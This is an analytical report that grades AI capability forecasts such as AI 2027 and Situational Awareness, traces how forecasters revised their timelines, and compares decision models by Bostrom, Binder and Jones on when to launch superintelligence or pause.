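A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as predicted. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the pace was about 0.2. A scorer can also compare how long an event was predicted to take with how long it took. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the pace was a third.

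The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was moving at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year for OpenAI against a prediction of $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. The speed-up of AI software research was far behind, at about 17% of the predicted level, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

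The result depends on how the scorer averages the predictions. The group sorted 15 predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the group was mostly uncertain about how capable AI would be with a given amount of computing power.

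A pace can be turned into a new set of dates by stretching the calendar. The story begins in April 2025, or 2025.25 in decimals, so at pace m:

new date = 2025.25 + (date in the story − 2025.25) / m

In the story, takeoff lasts through 2027, with AI fully automating coding near the start of the year and reaching superintelligence at the end. Those dates are 1.75 and 2.75 years after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, full automation of coding would come about 2.7 years after publication (1.75 / 0.65), and superintelligence about 4.2 years after (2.75 / 0.65).

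| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The calculation assumes one pace for the whole story. However, the predictions that had come due by February mostly concerned trends in spending, revenue and test scores, whereas the events of 2027 depend on AI doing AI research. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after it allowed for this with its own model, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

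In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%, with 75% as its working figure. Part of this increase may come from a change in which predictions the group graded. It had dropped those whose dates were long past, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable, but it means the February and August figures cover different sets of predictions.

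### Authors who grade themselves

Authors who grade their own scenario choose which predictions count, how to weight them and how to treat vague ones. Together, these choices can raise their score even if they are honest.

The score of the time-horizon forecast depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used. By February, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The group reported both figures. The first is the better test of the model, but the second measures progress against the curve that readers saw.

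Forecasters are also more likely to question a measure when it contradicts their forecast than when it supports it. In the August grading, the largest error was in the forecast of public attention to AI. A survey question showed no increase, and the group wondered whether it should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. A different measure may well have been better.

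Grading qualitative predictions requires even more judgment. The group judged that the scenario's account of unreliable but useful AI agents in 2025 was broadly accurate, and admitted that some of the scenario's other correct statements had been easy to predict. It also acknowledged that the scenario had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real gap was two months at most. In the chapter for mid-2026, China merges its AI projects under state direction, but the group saw no sign of this by August.

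The group led with 65% when it could have quoted 75% or 84%, and it published a spreadsheet with each prediction and its outcome, which suggests that the bias was modest. Outsiders have also reached similar or kinder verdicts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, "roughly one month behind the scenario". Five months of the scenario had taken six months, which is 83% of the predicted pace. At that pace the delay grows by about two months a year, which "one month behind" doesn't convey.

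### What forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest survey tested the forecasts of 421 people, many more than the five who wrote one scenario. Respondents forecast benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and OpenAI's risk ratings for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group as a whole expected fast progress.

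The table's last column shows their median forecasts after applying the pace multiplier. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised a score while the survey was open, the calculation starts from the higher score.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
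| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and two were almost exactly right. On Cybench, some respondents had ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous. The forecasts about the wider world were worse. Respondents expected the public to worry far more than it did, and expected companies to earn about half the revenue they did. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, but that explains only a little of the error. Even if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and tripled it, which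 was at the top of the range of growth rates many had used, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the survey than people who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. The questions measured how well people could project a benchmark a year ahead. The results gave almost no reason to prefer a short timeline to a long one, because people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

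Later forecasts, with deadlines at the end of 2026, have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Someone who heard a company leader predict something in six months and assumed it would take six to 18 would have done well. Most forecasters had expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such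 a famous problem by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86 if the September solution holds up.

The timing of Todd's article exaggerates the pattern somewhat. In October, it can already be clear that a forecast for December was too slow, because the result has arrived early, but not yet that it was too fast. This can't explain the largest misses, such as those about math, but it is a reason to score all the forecasts again in January.

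### Two years of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It has influenced policy debates as much as any forecast except *AI 2027*. A scorecard from mid-2026 graded eight of its main predictions.

| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
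| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment heads toward a trillion dollars | On track, and faster than predicted |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
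| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The one failed prediction matters because so much of the essay's policy advice depends on it. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories locked down so that rivals could not copy American algorithms, but freely downloadable Chinese models were only three to six months behind the best private ones. The prediction could still be graded correct if it is read to mean only that the most capable models would remain private, as they have.

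Three predictions on track and one wrong don't give the essay a 75% success rate overall, because the ones on track are mainly about growth in spending, computing power and ability, while the ones still open are about what governments will do and whether AI will speed up AI research. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, likewise finds that the technical forecasts in *What 2026 looks like* held up much better than its political and cultural ones. Someone considering a pause should judge the two kinds of forecast separately, because a forecaster who was right about past training runs has earned some trust about the next one, but much less about how Congress or Beijing will react to it.

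### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

Scoring an old forecast is useful mainly for improving the next one. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more often and more openly than almost anyone else. Its timelines grew longer during 2025, and the model it published that December gave later dates than *AI 2027* had. It then moved its dates earlier three times in 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
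|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR, which is harder | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly cited faster growth in time horizons. They also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies had kept predicting that research would soon be automated, even as the dates they had given approached. The forecasters gave this a little weight, reasoning that if nobody inside the companies had expected AC by 2029, that would have been good evidence against it arriving by then.

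The August revision used new methods but moved the dates less, and the group said little had changed. Kokotajlo also used the scenario's grade as a separate forecasting method. A pace of 75% implied AC in mid-2027 and 60% implied early 2028, so he moved his date one month earlier than his model's. His colleagues adjusted their models' results in the other direction. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which he thought was too confident, so he cut it to 60%. Lifland moved his model's date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030. By August, he thought his own date looked closer to the truth.

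Then METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues all now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

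The new estimate also changed the scenario's score on the measure most important to its plot. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that the group reproduced the scenario's trends in its model and found that the 1.7-fold speed-up should have come around April 2027, two years after publication. It came after 19 months, almost 1.3 times the predicted pace. In February, a closely related measure had been at 17% of the predicted level. A measure that can go from far behind to well ahead in nine months is a poor basis for extending a forecast's timeline.

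### Conditioning a model on surprising evidence

The forecasters updated their model by filtering: they kept their old inputs but discarded every simulated run in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. They then read the date of SAR from the remaining runs.

The median date across those runs was February 2027. In a typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and it then sped up its own development. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than most of the surviving runs had shown.

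Simple extrapolations of research taste and of employees' reported speed-up gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028. Another method used the speed-up that AI adds with each point on the ECI, which has been rising. It gave July 2027 if AI gave hardly any speed-up a year earlier, or December if employees' reports were accurate. With the filtered model included, the results span more than a year.

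Filtering is a sound way to learn from evidence if the model is roughly right and the evidence is reliable, but both are in doubt here. When the observed outcome falls in the most extreme 4% of a model's runs, the cause may be chance. The model may also have left something out, in which case the surviving runs could match November for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to the next year. The forecasters looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. The number they filtered on was also a guess, since it combined METR's uncertain estimate of the overall pace with METR's judgment of AI's share.

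How much a forecaster should revise a forecast depends on how reliable the new evidence is, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI research is on a fast path and an 80% chance that it is on a slow one. A 1.7-fold speed-up by November had a 15% chance on the fast path and a 1% chance on the slow path, which gives it a 3.8% chance overall. If the forecaster learns for certain that the speed-up happened, the chance of the fast path rises from 20% to 79%. Suppose instead that the only evidence is an assessment that would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. If the assessment reports the speed-up, the chance of the fast path rises only to 32%.

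### Who disagrees with the November dates

Few prominent critics think the revision went in the wrong direction. Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He mainly complains that forecasters should have made much of this update before METR confirmed it, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace for months.

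Paul Christiano is roughly as worried as the AI Futures Project. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel as saying that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. *Cold Takes* (Valentine, 2026) gives TED-AI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, well below the AI Futures Project's range.

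Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, isn't convinced that better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips and data, could keep speeding up its own improvement long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, whereas Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that both considered even the lower probability high enough to call for a serious plan, although Patel had expected a debate between them.

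For a decision that has to be made in 2027, the forecasts' probabilities for the next three years are more useful to compare than their medians. The medians in this group run from 2027 to 2040, far enough apart to seem incompatible, while the probabilities differ by a factor of about three to five.

### Why nobody should be able to predict the next revision

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now, because the current probability must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is 40% today, and a report due in January is equally likely to be alarming, which would move the forecast to 60%, or reassuring, which would move it to 20%. The average is 40%, which matches today's forecast. If the average were 50%, the forecaster would be leaving something they already believe out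 of today's forecast.

Even so, a rise and a fall aren't always equally likely. A 10% chance of something happening this month will usually drift down to zero and occasionally jump to 100%. Medians can also drift predictably. In the invented forecast for SAR near the start of this report, the median was about 3.3 years away. If a year passes with no SAR and no other news, the median moves to 3.8 years from the original starting point, half a year later than before. The forecast gave a 90% chance of no SAR in that first year, so a forecaster whose median moves a little later each year may have made no mistake.

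The size of the revisions can be tested too. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes until the question is settled should add up to p(1 − p) on average. This is the same quantity that appeared in the Brier score as unavoidable uncertainty. For someone who starts at 50%, it is 0.25. A drop to 20% followed by a rise to 60% already gives 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, with the question still open. A forecaster can exceed the average by bad luck, but those who regularly do so are overreacting to news.

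Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such change. Its author had expected about a 15% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, raised this to just under 30% in 2026, and called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". A calibrated forecaster could easily make a change that large. Its square is about 0.02, while the squared changes in a calibrated forecast that starts at 15% are expected to add up to about 0.13 by the time the question resolves.

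A long series of moves in one direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026, which fits Mowshowitz's complaint. But three moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go in either direction, and the group had moved its dates later in 2025. That record is too short to show bias, and it gives no reason to expect the next revision to move the dates earlier again. A reader who does expect that should already be planning for an earlier date than the published one.

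### Relying on a date that keeps moving

Under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a reader asked whether large swings in the timeline would be visible well in advance or could come with little warning. Lifland's later forecasts showed that they can come with little warning. In August his median for AC was January 2030. In November, less than three months later, he thought SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027, so his expectations had moved more than two years earlier. Much of the evidence had been inside one company, and outsiders received it all at once.

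Revisions can also be abrupt, moving dates by many years, because an error in a single input compounds. According to a retrospective quoted in a reply to the same question, Cotra and Davidson's older forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but the two had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% to a factor of 243.

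A government can't start a two-year program when the median is 2028, cancel it when the median moves to 2032 and start again when it moves back. The lower percentiles were more useful here. In the August forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published, his 10th percentile for AC was June 2027, two and a half years before his median. An official who read only the median would have thought in August that there was time to wait and in November that there was none. If the official had instead asked Lifland for the chance of AC by the end of 2027, the answer would have been above 10% in August, and preparations could have started then, before the figure rose much higher in November. The lower percentiles aren't fully reliable either, since the group's most aggressive model had assigned very little probability to what METR found. Anyone using these distributions should assume that the real chance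 of a very early or very late date is somewhat higher than the published figure.

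## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of haste

Knowing exactly when superintelligence will be possible would not settle whether to launch it then or wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people whom it might have saved die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs both effects to calculate when to launch. He compares a launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His results mostly favor short waits even when the risk is high, which surprised many readers because he had been one of the best-known advocates of caution about AI.

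### Launching now or never

The simplest version leaves out timing. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises average life expectancy if:

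(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Developing superintelligence would raise a person's life expectancy if the risk of it killing them is below about 97%. This break-even risk depends on radical life extension. If superintelligence raised survivors' remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The calculation behind that figure shows only that average life expectancy rises, and it compares launching now with never launching. Someone facing a risk that high would normally want to wait until it was lower.

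### The stopping rule

Adding time takes four quantities:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- P is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- k is the rate at which safety work lowers P. It is a continuous rate, so a fall of 10% a year means a k of 0.105.

Suppose the launch moves back by a year. A share m0 of the population dies during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of 1/m1 more years. In return, the risk falls by about k × P, which is worth kP/m1 years to the average person, and everyone gets about one more year of ordinary life. Waiting is worthwhile if:

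kP/m1 + 1 > m0(1 − P)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in P gives the stopping rule, which is to wait as long as:

P > (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

The appendix to Bostrom's paper reaches the same condition by finding the launch date that maximizes expected life-years. Solved for the length of the wait, starting from a risk of P₀, it is:

t = (1/k) × ln[P₀(m0 + k) / (m0 − m1)]

If t is negative, the best time to launch is now. If k is zero, the threshold is 97%, the same as in the version without timing. The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%.

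| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Best wait | Share of people who die waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 9% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 4% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 year | 2% |

If launching now carries a 50% risk, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least 1.2 percentage points. Safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year lowers it by 5 points in the first year, so waiting is clearly better. Launching is better if the work removes only 1% a year, which lowers the risk by half a point. As the risk falls toward zero, the required reduction rises to 2.4 points, because people who die waiting lose a better chance of a long life.

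Someone who reruns the model every year will get a shorter wait each time and eventually launch, because P falls each year while the threshold stays the same. One commenter had worried that the wait would never shorten. Another found a misprint in the published table of waits. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, not the printed 14.3.

### Why very fast and very slow safety progress both favor launching early

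If safety work is very fast, the risk drops below the threshold within a year or two. If it is very slow, the threshold is high because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is longest when safety work moves at a pace between these extremes. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, it is best not to wait.

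In the model, if progress on making superintelligence safe is slow, it is best to launch immediately at a 50% risk, since everyone now alive will eventually die anyway and waiting won't improve the odds much. This result is hard to accept, because many people who believed that researchers had almost no idea how to make superintelligence safe would take that as a reason not to build it.

That result also depends heavily on its assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before it, the centuries after a successful launch count for much less, while the years they could lose soon keep most of their value. Bostrom's tables show how this and two other changes affect the best wait when the starting risk is 50%.

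| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less in a long life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

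When safety progress is slow, the best length of delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on value judgments about which reasonable people disagree. Those judgments hardly matter if safety progress is fast.

The effect of discounting can also reverse. If life after launch is longer than life now but no better, a higher discount rate always means a longer wait. But if it is twice as good, impatience makes people want it sooner. With risk falling 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% then shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. Even an infinitely good life after launch would still leave a wait of 3.6 years at a 3% discount rate, because people would want to improve their chance of reaching it.

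The length of life after launch matters less than one might expect. A commenter objected that 1,400 years was arbitrary and wrongly claimed that a billion would make the model favor an immediate launch almost everywhere. With risk falling 10% a year, a billion years shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, while cutting the figure to 60 lengthens the wait to about 19.5 years.

How long people would live without superintelligence matters more. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the wait would grow from 9.4 years to 15.3. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, but he gives no probability for it. Critics reasonably called this a gap in a paper so careful about other uncertainties.

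The best date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at the same level and falls 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live would want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, favors an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But this assumes that they would get the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by a few hours.

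### Hurrying to the capability, then pausing

Safety work is unlikely to proceed at a constant rate. Researchers can only study weaker systems until superintelligence exists. They can then test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, the capability arrives in five years, and until then the risk falls by 10% a year. After arrival, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the following five years and 2% from then on. The remaining risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years after arrival, compared with 41% over the five years before it. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause before deployment lasts 1.3 years and leaves a risk of about 15%.

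This is the best argument for pausing late. Counting life-years only, a 1.3-year pause after the capability arrives adds about 142 years to average life expectancy in this scenario, compared with about 18 for an equally long pause beforehand if nobody pauses later. The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is most valuable late. But the size of the advantage depends on the rates Bostrom assumed, which he supports with a plausible story but no measurements.

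He also lets the decision-maker speed up the period before the capability exists. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to do so and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying makes sense only if the pause follows. The next table shows average life expectancy, in years, under four outcomes, starting from a 50% risk and again counting only life-years. "Hurrying" means having the capability immediately instead of in five years, which is the extreme case the model allows.

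| Outcome | Early safety work removes 10% of risk a year | Early safety work removes 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry, then pause | 1,022 | 1,002 |
| Hurry, no pause | 700 | 700 |
| Normal pace, then pause | 1,017 | 960 |
| Normal pace, no pause | 875 | 762 |

If early safety work is moderately productive, hurrying gains about 5 years if the pause happens and loses about 175 years if it doesn't. Hurrying is then the better plan only if the decision-maker is at least about 97% sure that the pause will happen. If early work is half as productive, the threshold falls to about 60%. Both thresholds are hard to meet, because no government yet has the tools to impose a pause and a company that stops alone may lose its lead. The argument for saving a pause until late is therefore much stronger than the argument for hurrying to reach that point.

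Bostrom also considers a case in which nobody knows how risky the finished system is. Researchers test it repeatedly, and riskier systems are more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests keep going well and later if they don't, so testing only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk at launch. In another, it lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk.

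### How a pause can backfire

The calculations so far treat a pause as a delay with no side effects, but Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful developers or, if the rules exempted national security, into the military, with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that capability jumped when it ended and nobody had time to adapt. Enforcing the pause could require a system of control that remained after it was no longer needed.

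A temporary pause might also become permanent. The people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and decades later their successors will be in the same position. Bostrom considers this danger greatest under an international ban, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. It is smallest when a leading company uses part of its lead for extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up.

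One critic in the online discussion replied that many items on the list describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also cover chips and algorithms, for example, so capability would not jump when it ended. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses the list to argue against pausing in principle. But a government has to choose among the pauses it could carry out, and should account for the chance that a pause fails.

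Suppose the current risk is 20%, so that under the model a year's pause must lower it by at least 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. The pause has a three in four chance of lowering the risk by 4 points and a one in four chance of raising it by 6. On average it lowers the risk by 1.5 points, which is not quite enough. If better preparation cut the chance of raising the risk to one in ten, the average reduction would be 3 points, and the pause would be well worthwhile.

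### Who counts

All these results are based only on the interests of people who are alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, someone who has not been born loses nothing if humanity dies out, so extinction is bad only because it kills the people who exist at the time.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the conclusions of Bostrom's paper reckless. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, which gives great weight to people who might live in the distant future. Häggström cares about future generations himself, a concern the model leaves out. He also thinks the model misrepresents people alive today, because it measures their well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would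 reject the question instead of answering 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

Bostrom states openly that his analysis leaves out future people and that it does not by itself support any policy. Häggström thinks these caveats give Bostrom deniability, because readers come away with the case for speed while Bostrom can answer any objection by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future people.

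Bostrom answered similar criticisms from others in the online discussion. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complicated view, so its implications were worth knowing. He added that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. On consent, he compared the analysis to advice for a patient, who still makes the final decision.

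The last reply is weaker than the others, because a launch would risk everyone's life rather than one patient's. The point about governments is true but incomplete. A government can care less about future people than about present ones without being indifferent to extinction, and even a little concern for future people changes the answer a great deal. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%.

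The same commenter pointed out that the basic model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would find a proposal to kill 97% of people monstrous, yet it would at least leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, and would leave a very unequal result. Those differences explain why someone might object more to the killing, but the model still gives no weight to the fact that a 97% risk to everyone could end humanity.

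### Counting humanity's survival instead

Binder, in a 2021 model that Bostrom summarizes, starts from the opposite end. The only goal is for humanity to survive and build a safe superintelligence. Waiting is costly because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing, in proportional terms, exactly as fast as the background risk of extinction. If r is that yearly risk, and P falls at rate k as before, the rule is to wait as long as:

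P > r / (r + k)

This is Bostrom's rule with m1 set to zero and r in place of m0. The two models give different results, almost entirely because 2.5% of people die each year, while the yearly chance of human extinction is far smaller. The table assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year and a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for people alive now | Best wait for humanity's survival |
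|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

Binder's rule eventually leads to a launch, since even a small yearly background risk adds up, but it requires a much safer system than Bostrom's rule does. If the system's risk falls 10% a year, the threshold for launching is about 1%, compared with 19% under Bostrom's rule. Someone who thinks the background risk is higher will wait less. At 1% a year, the wait falls from 38 years to about 17. The rule also gives a government that fears its own destruction a reason to launch sooner than would be best for humanity as a whole.

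The two rules give a range of pause lengths for people who care about both present and future people. If risk falls 50% a year, the range is about four to eight years, and a moderate pause looks sensible under either rule. If risk falls 1% a year, the range is zero to 170 years, and the choice depends almost entirely on how one weighs present people against future people.

### Jones's economic model

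The economist Charles Jones weighs extinction against income. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as people use it. Suppose it adds growth of g a year at a yearly extinction risk of d. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

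g / d > v

As people become richer, an extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more, so v rises until the gamble stops being worthwhile. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. Suppose g is 10%, d is 1% and v starts at 6. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

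People who disagree only about the value of getting richer can therefore differ by a factor of eight on how much risk is acceptable. Bostrom adds in his summary that the tolerable risk rises sharply if AI also reduces mortality. Extra income is worth less the richer people are, but extra years of life can directly offset the years they stand to lose. This is why such high risks are acceptable in his own model, where the main reward is a longer life.

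In Jones's simplest model, a pause has no benefit because the yearly risk never falls. Houlden (2024), in an extension also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, allows a pause to make AI safer. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code. The program had been choosing the best pause among nearby options instead of the best one overall, and in the corrected version pausing is the better choice in some cases where it wasn't before. Models like these can easily produce plausible but wrong answers, so it's worth having someone else rerun one before relying on it.

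### Where a capability forecast enters

Decision-makers can use a timeline to judge when they will face the choice and how much safety work can happen first. The next table shows the best pause for Bostrom's scenarios with a starting risk of 50%. These scenarios include the discounting and other adjustments described above, and the burst of safety progress after the capability arrives. The headings give the rates of safety work before that burst.

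| Capability arrives | Risk on arrival, falling 5% a year | Best pause | Risk on arrival, falling 10% a year | Best pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 1.3 years | 50% | 4.1 years |
| In 5 years | 39% | 1.3 years | 30% | 1.3 years |
| In 10 years | 30% | 1.3 years | 17% | 1 year |
| In 20 years | 18% | 11 months | 6% | 4 months |

In the slower case, the best pause lasts 1.3 years whether the arrival date is now or ten years away, because that is how long the burst of fast safety progress lasts. An earlier date still matters a great deal, since it means a higher risk on arrival and less time to prepare for a pause.

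The whole distribution of possible arrival dates matters, not only the average. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. If the capability is certain to arrive in ten years, the risk on arrival is 17%. If it is equally likely to arrive in one year or in 19, the average wait is still ten years, but the average risk on arrival is 26%, because arriving nine years early raises the risk more than arriving nine years late lowers it.

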